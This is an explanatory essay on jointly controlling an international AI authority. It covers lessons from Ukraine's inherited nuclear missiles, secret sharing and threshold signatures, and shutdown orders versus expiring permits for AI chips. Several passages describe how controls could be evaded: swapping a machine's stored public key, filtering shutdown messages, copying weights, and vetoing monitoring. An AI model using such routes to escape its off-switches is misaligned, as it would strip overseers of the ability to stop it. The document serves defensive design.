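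### Ukraine's search for a blocking button

Ukraine's leaders mostly wanted to prevent a launch from their territory, not to order one. On 2 April 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk called a meeting of officials, scientists and weapons engineers, who discussed a "blocking button". Yakov Aizenberg ran Khartron, a Ukrainian company that had designed guidance systems for Soviet missiles. He told the meeting, according to Budjeryn, that engineers couldn't build one into the command system without Russia's consent. A week later Ukraine's parliament nevertheless called for "technical means" to prevent the use of the weapons.

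Aizenberg's company had helped to build the missiles, so his opinion deserves a good deal of weight. It also applies to an AI authority. A state with excellent engineers and the machines on its own soil may still be unable to add a veto to a system that someone else controls, so the veto has to be part of the original design.

Kravchuk could take what he called administrative control. Ukraine paid the troops who looked after the missiles, and many of them swore allegiance to it. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, a report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found that Moscow nevertheless kept operational control. Troops loyal to Ukraine might have been able to obstruct a launch, for example by cutting cables, but nobody ever tested this.

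Breaking the locks would have been a more drastic solution. Time magazine reported that senior Russian officers expected Ukraine to decipher the codes in six months to a year. *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (Euromaidan Press, 2023) cites unnamed Western analysts who thought Ukraine could establish complete operational control in 12 to 18 months. Both figures need caution, because the Russian officers had a reason to make the danger look close and Euromaidan Press uses its figure to argue that the weapons were not useless to Ukraine. The figures also measure different things, since a country that has broken the codes must still aim, maintain and eventually replace the weapons.

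Those other tasks were difficult, as SIPRI's comparison of the two types of missile in Ukraine indicates.

| | SS-19 | SS-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in Ukraine | 130 | 46 |
| Country that built the missile | Russia | Ukraine |
| Origin of blocking devices and targeting programs | Largely Ukraine | Russia |
| Main obstacle to use against Russia | Toxic liquid fuel, and maintenance that Ukraine couldn't properly do | No ability to hit targets closer than about 2,000 km |

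Ukraine therefore knew more about the locks on the missiles it couldn't maintain than about the locks on the missiles it had built. Aiming either type at new targets would probably have required satellite measurements that Ukraine didn't have. The cruise missiles carried by its bombers had simpler locks but the same targeting problem. Only Russia had factories that could design and produce warheads, Budjeryn told Arms Control Today in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*.

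The longer the weapons stayed in service, the more it mattered who could maintain them. A Soviet long-range missile had a guaranteed life of about seven to ten years, during which its manufacturer supplied the parts. Volodymyr Horbulin, later a national security adviser, recalled that Ukraine lacked the money and the time to turn an arsenal that depended on Russian maintenance into an independent one. Russia also depended partly on Ukraine. At the meeting in April 1992, the chief designer of Ukraine's main missile bureau pointed out that Russia needed Ukrainian maintenance for its own SS-18 missiles, and suggested trading this for Russian care of the warheads in Ukraine.

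Possessing the weapons gave Ukraine more bargaining power than its formal right to approve a launch did. Early in 1992 Kravchuk stopped sending shorter-range weapons to Russia, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was destroying them, and he resumed only after Yeltsin agreed to a way of checking. Ukraine could also obstruct the removal of the long-range missiles and keep out American inspectors. In January 1994 Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the material in the warheads. SIPRI notes that Ukraine insisted on receiving the fuel at the same pace as it gave up the warheads. The last warheads left Ukraine in May 1996.

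Belarus used the same kind of power more briefly. In July 1995 its new president, Alyaksandr Lukashenka, suspended the removal of the last 18 missiles, although he had no means of firing them. Russia's defence minister had to travel to Minsk to discuss it, and the last of the missiles didn't leave until November 1996.

Ukraine also received security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, which included a promise to consult if questions arose about the commitments. The consultation clause was first used in March 2014, while Russian troops were seizing Crimea.

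### Where an AI authority would be different

A nuclear weapon sits idle until someone fires it, so a government with one of two keys can exercise its veto by doing nothing. An authority that monitors chips or runs models operates continuously, and it will keep operating if a key holder does nothing. A dual key can therefore control steps that need fresh consent, such as loading a new model. To stop a system that is already running, the states need a shutdown command that works on the machines or a permission that expires.

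Software can also be copied, which weakens the kind of bargaining power that Ukraine got from possessing warheads. Ukraine could demand fuel in return for each trainload it sent to Russia, because a warhead in Russia was no longer in Ukraine. A host state that hands over a drive containing model weights may have kept a copy, and an inspector can't easily prove that it hasn't.

Maintenance would also matter sooner. A Soviet missile's customer came to depend on its maker for parts over a period of years, but a large computing system may need new software every few weeks, and the people who write each update could use it to change what the keys control.

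Some of MacAskill's smaller founders would have leverage, much as Ukraine did through its missile factory. The four in the chip supply chain could refuse to supply the project if the United States broke the agreement. This would hurt a project that needed to keep growing, but it would do little in an emergency because the chips already in American data centres could keep running for years.

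## Splitting a key so that several states must act together

States that set up an AI authority could build in a veto from the start, whereas Ukraine's engineers could not add one to a command system that Russia controlled. The basic mathematics, known as secret sharing, has existed since 1979. It splits a secret, such as a cryptographic key, so that only an authorized group of holders can rebuild it. The simplest version needs only multiplication, addition and remainders.

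### Eleven scientists and a cabinet

Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists keep secret papers in a cabinet and want it to open only if at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need at least 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

The numbers are so large because every group of five scientists needs its own lock. Five people mustn't be able to open the cabinet, so there must be at least one lock they have no key to. Any sixth person who joins them must be able to open that lock, so all six of the other scientists need a key to it. Two different groups of five can't be shut out by the same lock, because together they have at least six members, who must be able to open everything. Eleven scientists can form 462 different groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist needs a key for every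 group he doesn't belong to, which comes to 252 keys.

With padlocks, seven states with a threshold of five would need 35 locks, and each state would hold 15 keys. That is just about manageable, but the numbers grow very fast as more holders join. In Shamir's scheme, each holder keeps a single number no longer than the secret, however many holders there are.

Shamir wanted to solve a problem much like the always/never dilemma. If a company keeps its key in one safe, a fire or a sudden death can make the key unavailable. If it makes several copies, a thief has more chances to steal one. With a 4-of-7 threshold, the holders can still recover the key after losing any three shares, and a thief who steals three shares learns nothing about the key. Shamir thought such schemes were ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", a description that fits most treaty partners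 fairly well.

### A curve through a hidden point

Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a curve of the form a + bx + cx². With fewer points, infinitely many lines or curves fit. Shamir's scheme hides the secret in the number a, which is the height of the curve where x is zero. Each holder gets the height at a different value of x. For a threshold of m, the dealer (whoever creates the shares) uses a polynomial whose highest power of x is m − 1 and picks every coefficient except the secret at random.

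Suppose five states want a 3-of-5 threshold and the secret is 13. The dealer picks 5 and 2 at random, which gives the polynomial f(x) = 13 + 5x + 2x². The scheme uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, here 31, which means it keeps only the remainder after division by 31, so 31 counts as 0 and 32 as 1.

| State | Value of 13 + 5x + 2x² | Share (remainder after dividing by 31) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 + 5 + 2 = 20 | 20 |
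| 2 | 13 + 10 + 8 = 31 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 + 15 + 18 = 46 | 15 |
| 4 | 13 + 20 + 32 = 65 | 3 |
| 5 | 13 + 25 + 50 = 88 | 26 |

To recover the secret, three states multiply their shares by certain weights and add the results. For states 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1:

3 × 20 − 3 × 0 + 1 × 15 = 75 = 13 (modulo 31)

These weights work because they cancel everything except the secret. The term 5x contributes 3 × 5 − 3 × 10 + 15, which is zero, and the term 2x² contributes 3 × 2 − 3 × 8 + 18, which is also zero. The secret, 13, is multiplied by 3 − 3 + 1, which is 1, so it is unchanged.

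The weights depend only on which states take part, so anyone can calculate them. To find state i's weight, divide j by j − i for every other participating state j, and multiply the results. State 1's weight in this group is 2/1 × 3/2 = 3. If states 3, 4 and 5 take part instead, the weights are 10, −15 and 6, and the sum is 150 − 45 + 156 = 261, which again leaves a remainder of 13.

Now suppose that only states 1 and 2 cooperate. From their shares, 20 and 0, they can work out that the secret equals 60 plus state 3's share, modulo 31. If state 3 has 15, the secret is 13. If state 3 has 16, the secret is 14. Each of the 31 possible secrets matches exactly one possible share for state 3, and because the dealer chose the coefficients at random, all 31 are equally likely. The two states therefore know no more about the secret than someone with no shares, and a faster computer wouldn't help them.

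If the dealer had used ordinary arithmetic with whole, non-negative coefficients instead of remainders, states 1 and 2 would hold 20 and 31. They could then work out that the secret must be 9, 11, 13 or 15. With remainders, they can't rule out any possible secret. A real scheme uses a prime with dozens of digits, so guessing is hopeless.

George Blakley independently published a different, geometric scheme in the same year. Three planes, like two walls and a floor, meet at a single point, which can serve as the secret. Simmons (1990) explains in *How to (Really) Share a Secret* that the simplest version leaks information. A holder who knows one plane knows that the point lies on it, and two holders can narrow it down to a line. Simmons's remedy is to make the secret the point where a publicly known line crosses a hidden plane, and to give each holder a point on that plane. Two holders then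 learn nothing, because for every position on the line there is a plane that passes through it and both of their points.

### Signing without assembling the key

In Shamir's example, a company signs its cheques with a secret key. Three executives put their cards into a machine, which rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. The company has to trust the machine to destroy the key. If someone has tampered with the machine, it can keep a copy of the key after the first cheque, and whoever retrieves that copy can then sign cheques alone.

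An authority that signs orders regularly would face this danger each time it signed. Signing one harmless order would be enough to expose the key for all later ones. A threshold signature avoids the danger because m of n holders produce it together without assembling the whole key.

One widely studied method is FROST. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it for the Internet Research Task Force. FROST builds on the Schnorr signature, which one person can make alone. Schnorr signatures use a kind of arithmetic in which anyone can multiply a fixed public value B by a number s, but nobody can in practice work out s from the result, sB. The number s is the private key and sB is the public key.

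To sign a message, the signer picks a random number r and computes R = rB. A public formula, a hash, then turns R, the public key and the message into a number c, which changes unpredictably if anyone alters the message. The signer computes

z = r + cs

and publishes R and z as the signature. Anyone can check that zB equals R + c(sB), which will be true only if the signer used the right s. The random number r conceals s. The signer must never use it for two messages, because anyone could then subtract one signature from the other and solve for the private key.

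The formula for z contains only additions and multiplications, so several states can each compute a part of it. In FROST, the states sign in two rounds, and a coordinator passes messages between them.

1. Each participating state picks secret random numbers for this signature only. It multiplies them by B and sends the results to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends every participant the message and the full list of these results. Each state calculates c, multiplies it by its own key share and by its weight, adds its secret random number and returns the total.

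The coordinator then adds up the totals. Suppose that states 1, 2 and 3 from the earlier example are signing, c is 2 and their random numbers are 4, 9 and 7. State 1 returns 4 + 2 × 3 × 20 = 124, which is 0 modulo 31. State 2 returns 9, and state 3 returns 7 + 2 × 1 × 15 = 37, which is 6. The sum is 15. One signer with the whole key, 13, and the random number 20 would have got the same result, since 20 + 2 × 13 = 46, which is also 15, but the three states got it without anyone computing the key.

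This example simplifies the protocol slightly. In FROST, each state uses two random numbers and multiplies one by a factor that depends on the message and on what all the participants sent in the first round. This blocks a forgery attack that worked against earlier threshold versions of the Schnorr signature.

A finished threshold signature looks exactly like one from a single signer, so a chip needs to store only one public key and doesn't have to count how many states signed. Simmons worried about shared controls that take effect far away, such as a warhead code that might prove wrong only when the missile arrived. With a threshold signature, the states can check the signature against the public key before they send the order.

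A state that wants to prevent a shutdown can join the signing group and send a wrong number, which makes the signature invalid and forces the group to start again. Connolly and colleagues point out that the coordinator can check each state's contribution separately, identify the culprit and leave it out next time. A state that doesn't reply produces no such evidence, so the group needs a deadline. With seven states, a threshold of five and two saboteurs, the other five could lose at most two attempts if they excluded a saboteur after each failure. The delay would be short if the delegates were already at their terminals.

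The coordinator can't forge a signature, but it can refuse to pass on messages, so people outside the authority's staff should also be able to do the job. FROST can also run without a single coordinator, and each state could have the software to take over the role.

### Creating a key that nobody has seen

So far an honest dealer has created the key and handed out the shares. A dishonest dealer could give some states false shares. Suppose state 5 receives 27 instead of 26. States 1, 2 and 3 will notice nothing, because their shares still give 13. But states 3, 4 and 5 will get 19, and their signature will fail. If the authority acted as dealer, it could give worthless shares to the states it thought most likely to vote for a shutdown.

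Verifiable secret sharing lets each holder check its share on arrival. The dealer publishes each coefficient of the polynomial multiplied by B, in this case 13B, 5B and 2B. State 5 can use these to calculate what its own share multiplied by B should be:

13B + 5 × 5B + 25 × 2B = 88B = 26B

If it received 27, it gets 27B from its share and knows that something is wrong. With numbers as long as those used in practice, nobody can work out the coefficients from the published values. The states must also check that they all see the same published values, because otherwise a dealer could prepare a different polynomial for each of them.

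The check doesn't prevent the dealer from keeping a copy of the key. In *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, Ingemarsson and Simmons (1991) observe that in commercial or international settings there is often nobody all the participants trust. They call schemes with a trusted dealer "autocratic" and propose a "democratic" alternative, in which every participant contributes equally to the secret.

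The scheme begins with a rule that requires unanimity. Each participant secretly picks a random number, and the sum of the numbers is the key. Even if all but one conspire, they know nothing about the key, because the missing number could be anything. Each participant then splits its number among others whom it trusts to act in its absence. For a 2-of-3 threshold, three bank vice-presidents each split their number between the other two. Any two of them can then open the vault, since they know their own numbers and can rebuild the third together.

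Ingemarsson and Simmons conclude that by accepting a 2-of-3 threshold, a participant has already agreed that the other two may act without it, so it loses nothing by splitting its number between them. A state that signs a treaty with a 5-of-7 threshold agrees that five others may use the key against its wishes. It should be sure that it accepts this before the key is created.

Modern distributed key generation applies the same idea to polynomials. Each state acts as dealer for its own polynomial and sends one point to each of the others. A state's key share is the sum of the points it has received. In this 2-of-3 example, the three states have chosen the constant terms 4, 10 and 30.

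| Sender and polynomial | Sent to state 1 | Sent to state 2 | Sent to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1: 4 + 7x | 11 | 18 | 25 |
| State 2: 10 + 3x | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| State 3: 30 + 5x | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Key share (sum modulo 31) | 28 | 12 | 27 |

The key is 4 + 10 + 30 = 44, or 13 modulo 31, but each state knows only its own part of that sum. Any two states can use the key together. For example, states 1 and 2 hold shares of 28 and 12, with weights of 2 and −1, and the weighted sum 2 × 28 − 12 is again 44.

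The key is unpredictable if at least one honest state chooses its contribution at random and no state can choose after seeing the others' contributions. A state that could do so might pick its own contribution to steer the result. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna 2026) therefore requires every participant to commit to its random choices before anyone reveals anything. The states can also use verifiable sharing, so that each checks every point it receives.

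Distributed key generation suits an international authority much better than a dealer does, because with a dealer the states could never rule out a hidden copy of the key. It takes more messages and more careful preparation, but the states would rarely need to do it. The computers that run it still need protection, and so do the shares afterwards. The states can also renew the shares without changing the key.

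### Rules that do more than count

Because states are unequal, a treaty might give some of them more say. Shamir suggested the simplest way to do this, giving more important people several shares each. Suppose a company's president has three shares, each vice-president has two and every other executive has one. With a threshold of three shares, the president can sign alone, a vice-president needs one other person, and any three ordinary executives can sign together.

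A treaty could divide the key shares according to its voting formula, but that might be wrong for an off-switch. In MacAskill's plan, the United States has 52% of the equity. If it held 52 of 100 key shares and a shutdown needed 67, the other holders, with 48, could not stop the machines without American consent.

Weights can also give a large state a bigger role without a veto. *Secret Sharing Scheme Realizing General Access Structure*, a 1987 paper by Ito, Saito and Nishizeki, showed that cryptographers can build a sharing scheme for any list of authorized groups, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. In the magazine's example, participant 4 can act with any one of the other three, and those three can also act together without participant 4. Giving participant 4 two shares and the others one each, with a threshold of three, would produce this rule. Four states could use it to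 let the most powerful member stop the machines with any one ally, while letting the other three stop them together if that member had seized the project.

Simmons worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers American nuclear weapons, and he considered several rules that Shamir's scheme didn't cover well. He disliked giving senior people more shares because they would have more secret material to protect. The extra material mattered when officers had to memorize their codes, but it would be a minor burden for a government with secure hardware.

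Simmons's treaty examples raise a more serious difficulty. Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union agree that neither may carry out an act alone. Each has a team at the site but does not fully trust its own people, so the act requires two Americans and two Soviets. The act must remain impossible even if every American and one Soviet agree to it. Simmons called this arrangement a compartmented scheme.

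Weighted shares can't produce this rule. Suppose each team has three members, the threshold is T shares, and the number of shares is a for each American and b for each Soviet. Two Americans and two Soviets must succeed, so 2a + 2b is at least T. Three Americans and one Soviet must fail, so 3a + b is less than T. One American and three Soviets must also fail, so a + 3b is less than T. Adding the last two inequalities shows that 4a + 4b is less than 2T, so 2a + 2b is less than T, which contradicts the first requirement.

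The solution is to split the key twice. If the key is 13, the Americans might get 20 and the Soviets 24, which add up to 44, or 13 modulo 31. Each side's number is random on its own. Each team then divides its number among its three members so that any two can recover it. All the Americans together can recover only the 20, and one Soviet share reveals nothing about the 24. Simmons extends the idea to three parties, any two of which must agree, and each participating team must supply two people.

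An AI authority could use this construction inside each key-holding state. If a state divides its share among three officials and requires two of them, a briber has to corrupt two people to get that share. The states could also make each rival group of countries a compartment and, for example, require two signatures from each group before the authority loads a new model. This rule would be dangerous for a shutdown order, because any one group could block it. The right rule depends on how states vote in practice, particularly on whether some always vote together.

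In a companion paper from Sandia, *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons discusses shares that should stay useless until an emergency. In his example, the twelve officers of a missile battery must be unable to launch in peacetime, even if all of them act together. If war seems near, their commander may want any two of them to be able to launch, in case an attack destroys his headquarters. Sending twelve new codes over a disrupted network would risk mistakes, so the officers receive their shares in advance and the commander sends one short number that activates the shares.

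The addition trick also works here, with the launch code equal to the sum of a number the commander keeps and a number the officers share with a 2-of-12 threshold. Until he sends his number, the officers know nothing about the code. If the crisis passes, the missile switches to a new code, so the number he sent no longer works.

Key-holding states could prepare a reserve group of officials in the same way, to replace delegates whom an attacker had killed or cut off. But whoever held the activating number could keep the reserve inactive, so the states should probably divide that number too, instead of leaving it with the authority's director.

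### Standards and quantum computers in 2026

FROST has a published specification but isn't an official standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose cryptographic standards many countries use, is still collecting proposals. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) invite researchers to submit methods for joint signing, decryption and key generation, with working code and test results. After a public analysis, NIST may recommend further steps.

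Researchers must present a preview of each method to NIST before submitting it in full. NIST lists 60 entries from three rounds of previews in 2026, including FROST. In November it had not set deadlines for the full submissions. States that wanted an officially standardized threshold signature for an AI authority would have to wait, probably for years.

The states might also need protection against quantum computers. Shamir's sharing is safe from them because fewer shares than the threshold reveal nothing about the secret. FROST is vulnerable because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work back from the public key sB to the private key s. An attacker with one could read the public key from any of the authority's chips and sign orders without any key shares. Porechna reports that a US executive order of June 2026 requires important federal systems to move to quantum-resistant signatures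 by the end of 2031. An authority founded now would expect to operate well beyond that date.

NIST has standards for quantum-resistant signatures by a single signer, but dividing the signing among several is harder. Under the main standard, ML-DSA, a signer often has to discard an attempt and start again, and several signers must do this without leaking their shares of the key. At least three teams have proposed threshold versions to NIST.

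According to the summary in NIST's *TCPT2* (2026), TALUS, one of these new methods, can produce a 3-of-5 threshold signature in about 1.5 milliseconds if the signers trust a piece of protected hardware, or about 4 milliseconds without the hardware if most signers are honest. But an earlier version had a flaw that could have let an attacker recover the key, and the team revised its slides in September to show the fix. States shouldn't yet rely on methods this new to control an off-switch.

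Another team in the same workshop pointed out that FROST is hard to prove secure, under standard assumptions, against an attacker who decides during the process which signers to corrupt. A government looking for key holders to bribe would behave this way. The team's variant, FaFROST, addresses the problem and can also identify a signer who makes a signing attempt fail.

The other quantum-resistant standards rely on hash functions, which cryptographers understand very well. But Porechna explains that splitting a hash-based signature efficiently is particularly hard, because the signers would have to compute the hash function jointly, which takes a lot of computation. Two teams have nevertheless submitted threshold versions to NIST.

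A simpler option, available today, is for each state to sign the order separately with its own quantum-resistant key and for the machine to count the valid signatures. Porechna objects that anyone who steals enough signing keys can authorize any order, and that a stolen key stays useful until someone replaces the matching public key. She works for a company that develops such systems for holding digital assets, and proposes a second check. The members jointly create two secret numbers, k₁ and k₂, which none of them knows. A formula turns each order's text into a number x, and enough members together can produce the "seal" k₁x + k₂. A thief would then need both the signing keys and the members' shares of k₁ and k₂, which members can store separately. Two seals from the same pair of secret numbers would reveal both numbers, so each pair can be used only once and the members have to prepare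 a supply in advance.

Separate signatures are attractive for an off-switch that states hardly ever use, even without the seal. The method is easy to inspect, and it records which governments signed, which a FROST signature doesn't show. But every machine has to store a list of public keys and the rule for counting them. When a state joins or leaves, someone must update the list on every machine, and whoever can do that could also add false states.

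The states could instead prepare now for threshold signatures that are not yet ready. NIST requires the threshold versions of its standard signatures to produce signatures that an ordinary checking program accepts. A chip built today to check ML-DSA signatures from a single signer could therefore accept, unchanged, a signature that five states produced together.

### What a valid signature proves

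If the mathematics is sound and nobody has stolen or copied shares, a valid signature under a 5-of-7 threshold proves that the holders of at least five shares took part, but not that five governments freely agreed. An official may have signed under threat, or one government may have obtained five shares.

A valid signature does not prove that the signers understood the order. FROST signs whatever message the coordinator supplies, and Connolly and colleagues leave it to each application to check that the message is acceptable. A delegate might see "stop the data centre in Canada" on the screen while the device signs an order to install new software everywhere. Each state needs its own device that shows the exact message being signed. The message should also name the site, the action and the time, or someone could save an old shutdown order and resend it after the machines had restarted.

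The greatest limitation of splitting a key is that it does not protect the machine that receives the order. An operator who replaces the public key stored in the machine with his own can make it reject the states' signature and accept his. The machine would then keep running even if the states sent it a validly signed shutdown order.

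## Choosing between a shutdown order and a permit that expires

Even a machine that stores the right public key will keep running if the shutdown order never reaches it, and someone who has captured a data centre can unplug the network cable or filter incoming messages. The states can instead issue expiring permits, which are signed, time-limited permissions to run, and have the machine stop unless it keeps receiving them. If a captor blocks messages, the machine then stops once its permit expires. However, machines may also stop by accident, or because a few states refuse to sign until they get something they want.

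### When a message doesn't arrive

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chose expiring permits for his chip design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call expiring permits the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it.

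This argument is very strong for stolen or smuggled chips. It is somewhat weaker for an AI authority, because the states would know where its data centres were and could keep their own staff and network lines there. But if a host state seized a data centre and expelled the staff, the other states would have the same problem as with a stolen chip.

Permits have their own weaknesses. Petrie points out that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing key would permanently disable the chips, and that chips cut off from the network would stop when their permits ran out. He recommends keeping backups of the key in several places and making each permit last for days, to leave time to deliver the next one by satellite or on a storage device.

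### How many refusals stop the machines

If a permit needs signatures from r of n states, it lapses and the machines stop once n − r + 1 states refuse, because only r − 1 are left to sign. The same number of refusals blocks a shutdown order that needs r signatures, but in that case the machines keep running.

For nine states, the formula gives these results:

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that stop the system | Refusals needed if three other states can't be reached |
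|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) includes an option close to the last row. A permit from any one of several major states would be enough to keep chips running, so those states would all have to agree before anyone's chips stopped.

When all nine states respond, a shutdown order that needs four signatures and a permit that needs six give states the same power, since any four can stop the machines under either rule. The rules differ when some states are silent. If an attacker cuts off three states, a shutdown order still needs four signatures from the remaining six, but a single refusal is enough to prevent a permit's renewal. A violator with one key could therefore escape enforcement under a shutdown rule by cutting off three other key holders. If a captor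 cuts off six states, the remaining three are too few to order a shutdown, but they are also too few to renew a permit, so the captor's machines will stop when the permit expires.

If MacAskill's plan used a permit that needed signatures from six of the nine founders, any four could stop the machines without American consent by refusing to renew it. The United States could keep the machines running only if five other founders kept signing. This would solve the problem with his kill switches, but it would also let four governments with a shared grievance halt the project.

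Routine renewals could make the signers careless. An official who signs an identical permit every week for three years may stop asking whether anything has changed at the data centre. Officials need to sign a shutdown order only when something goes wrong, so they are less likely to treat it as a formality, but they also get less practice.

### How long a permit should last

If a permit lasts a week and someone captures the data centre just after a renewal, they can use the machines for seven days. If the capture comes at a random moment, they have three and a half days on average. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the same trade-off for chips that must load new rules to renew their permits. With a three-month permit, an operator can ignore new rules for three months, but very frequent renewals are a burden. A one-way data link could reduce the burden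 by delivering permits without letting any data out of the building.

A permit can also expire after a set amount of computing instead of a set time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body give each chip a budget of operations, with the operator having to ask for more when it runs out. The proposal calls this a "pause button" and says it works without a permanent internet connection. A budget limits how much a captor can do with the machines but not when, because an idle chip doesn't use up its budget. An operator could leave chips idle for months to save up for a forbidden training run. The states could prevent this by giving each permit both a budget and an end date.

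A captor may need only hours to copy the model weights, so even a one-day permit could be too slow. The states could use both methods, with a shutdown order for speed and an expiring permit in case the order is blocked. The system would then have two ways to stop by mistake, but a captor would have to defeat both methods. The states could also renew a seven-day permit every day, which would give them six days to repair a broken connection before anything stopped.

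### Chips that need new rules every three months

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed security system for AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which could block work that broke a set of rules. Aarne and Petrie consider how several states might jointly control those rules on chips around the world, not just on an authority's own machines.

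Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme has two thresholds. The states or groups of states whose signatures count are called approvers, and all of them must sign any new version of the firmware, the built-in software that contains the rules. Each version expires after a set time, such as three months, and a chip without a valid version locks down. But a smaller fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current version. They suggest that the earliest versions might last only a month, so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly.

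The extension is meant to keep any one approver from demanding concessions in return for signing the next version. Without it, every chip would lock down if the approvers failed to agree. A state that had secretly found a way round the rules on its own chips would be especially dangerous, because it could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. If five of nine approvers can extend the old version, one state can still block a change in the rules, but stopping the chips takes five refusals.

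A low threshold for extensions creates another way to cheat. Suppose all nine approvers accept stricter rules after new evidence of danger, but one signature is enough to extend the old ones. A state could secretly sign an extension and keep using the old rules in some of its data centres, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed.

Raising the threshold makes this harder but brings back the hostage problem. With three approvers and a threshold of two, for example, any two can make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could also prove to outsiders which version they are running, though a state might claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Another possibility is to keep each approver's key in a protected device that numbers everything it signs, so the approver can't secretly authorize two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details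 of such a device to further research.

A chip whose firmware has expired could fall back on a restrictive set of baseline rules instead of stopping completely. Nobody could revoke these rules, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. They might allow any computation on a small group of chips with slow outside connections, as well as particular tasks that the authorities had approved as safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards. Many chips that run finished models could then work without a permit, and mainly developers would need one.

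The baseline would make refusals less disastrous, and Aarne and Petrie think it might make extensions unnecessary. But it would be hard to build, especially in early versions, and hard to set at the right level. It has to allow enough to protect people but not so much that the permit no longer controls anything important. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that engineers couldn't repair a security flaw in the baseline without the users' cooperation. People may also irrevocably approve a model and only later discover that it is dangerous. An AI authority should therefore exclude its most capable models from any baseline, since a captor could keep using whatever the baseline allowed.

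Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto instead of trying to weaken it. AI development would then continue only with the consent of every major party, which might be reasonable if a mistake could endanger all of them. They think this would be most practical if the veto applied to chips used for research and development, while chips in critical services followed the baseline rules.

This is a good argument for a veto over starting something new, because waiting usually does less harm than a disaster. It is much weaker for services people already use. It also assumes that nobody can continue in secret. Otherwise, a state could use its veto to hold back its rivals while it went ahead. Aarne and Petrie themselves expect major states not to accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

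### A monitor that one state could end

The United Nations Security Council has used expiring mandates for years, and two of them show how an interested party can use a veto. A resolution needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members and no veto from any of the five permanent members: the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. Renewing a mandate therefore doesn't require unanimity, but any of the five can block it.

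Until 2024, a panel of experts monitored compliance with the UN sanctions on North Korea. The Security Council had renewed the panel's mandate unanimously for 14 years, but Russia vetoed the next renewal on 28 March 2024. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*). The mandate expired on 30 April (Security Council Report, *May 2024 Monthly Forecast*, 2024).

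The American delegate said that in the previous year the panel had begun reporting on Russia's own violations. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. Russia said the panel was biased and the sanctions, which had no end date, no longer fitted the situation. Whatever its main motive, Russia was accused of breaking the sanctions and could end the monitoring by itself.

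According to the South Korean delegate, Russia had also wanted a one-year limit on all the sanctions in return for keeping the panel. This would have let Russia end the sanctions a year later with another veto. The other members refused, so the sanctions remained in force without a UN monitor. A group of countries later set up their own monitoring team.

An AI authority would run a similar risk if the systems it used to watch for forbidden training needed a permit from every key holder. A state that expected to be caught could refuse to sign. A safer design would let the monitoring continue until enough states ordered it to stop, and would use expiring permits for things that are more dangerous running than stopped, such as the authority's most capable models.

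### Sanctions that one state could restore

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the effect of the veto. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its earlier sanctions. The governments most worried about cheating feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions, so the negotiators added a mechanism called the snapback.

As Galbraith (2015) explains in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, any one of the seven states in the deal could notify the Council that it believed another was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. No state could veto their return, but a permanent member that wanted them back could veto the resolution.

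Galbraith identifies three choices in designing such a mechanism: who can trigger it, what standard they must meet and how long it takes to work. In Iran's case, one state's belief was enough, though the deal also required a dispute procedure of up to 35 days before the notice. The state could withdraw its notice during the 30 days that followed. Galbraith thought such a low threshold was worth its drawbacks for Iran, but recommended higher ones for most future resolutions.

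The United States had already left the Iran nuclear deal when it tried to use the snapback to restore UN sanctions on 20 August 2020, according to a memo published by Just Security (2020). The attempt didn't take effect, and the sanctions remained lifted five years later. A treaty with joint keys should therefore specify whether a state that leaves can still use its key.

In late August 2025, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking its commitments and triggered the snapback. On 19 September, the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that four members supported it, nine opposed it and two abstained. The resolution failed for lack of votes, so nobody needed to use a veto. A week later, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a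 six-month delay by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

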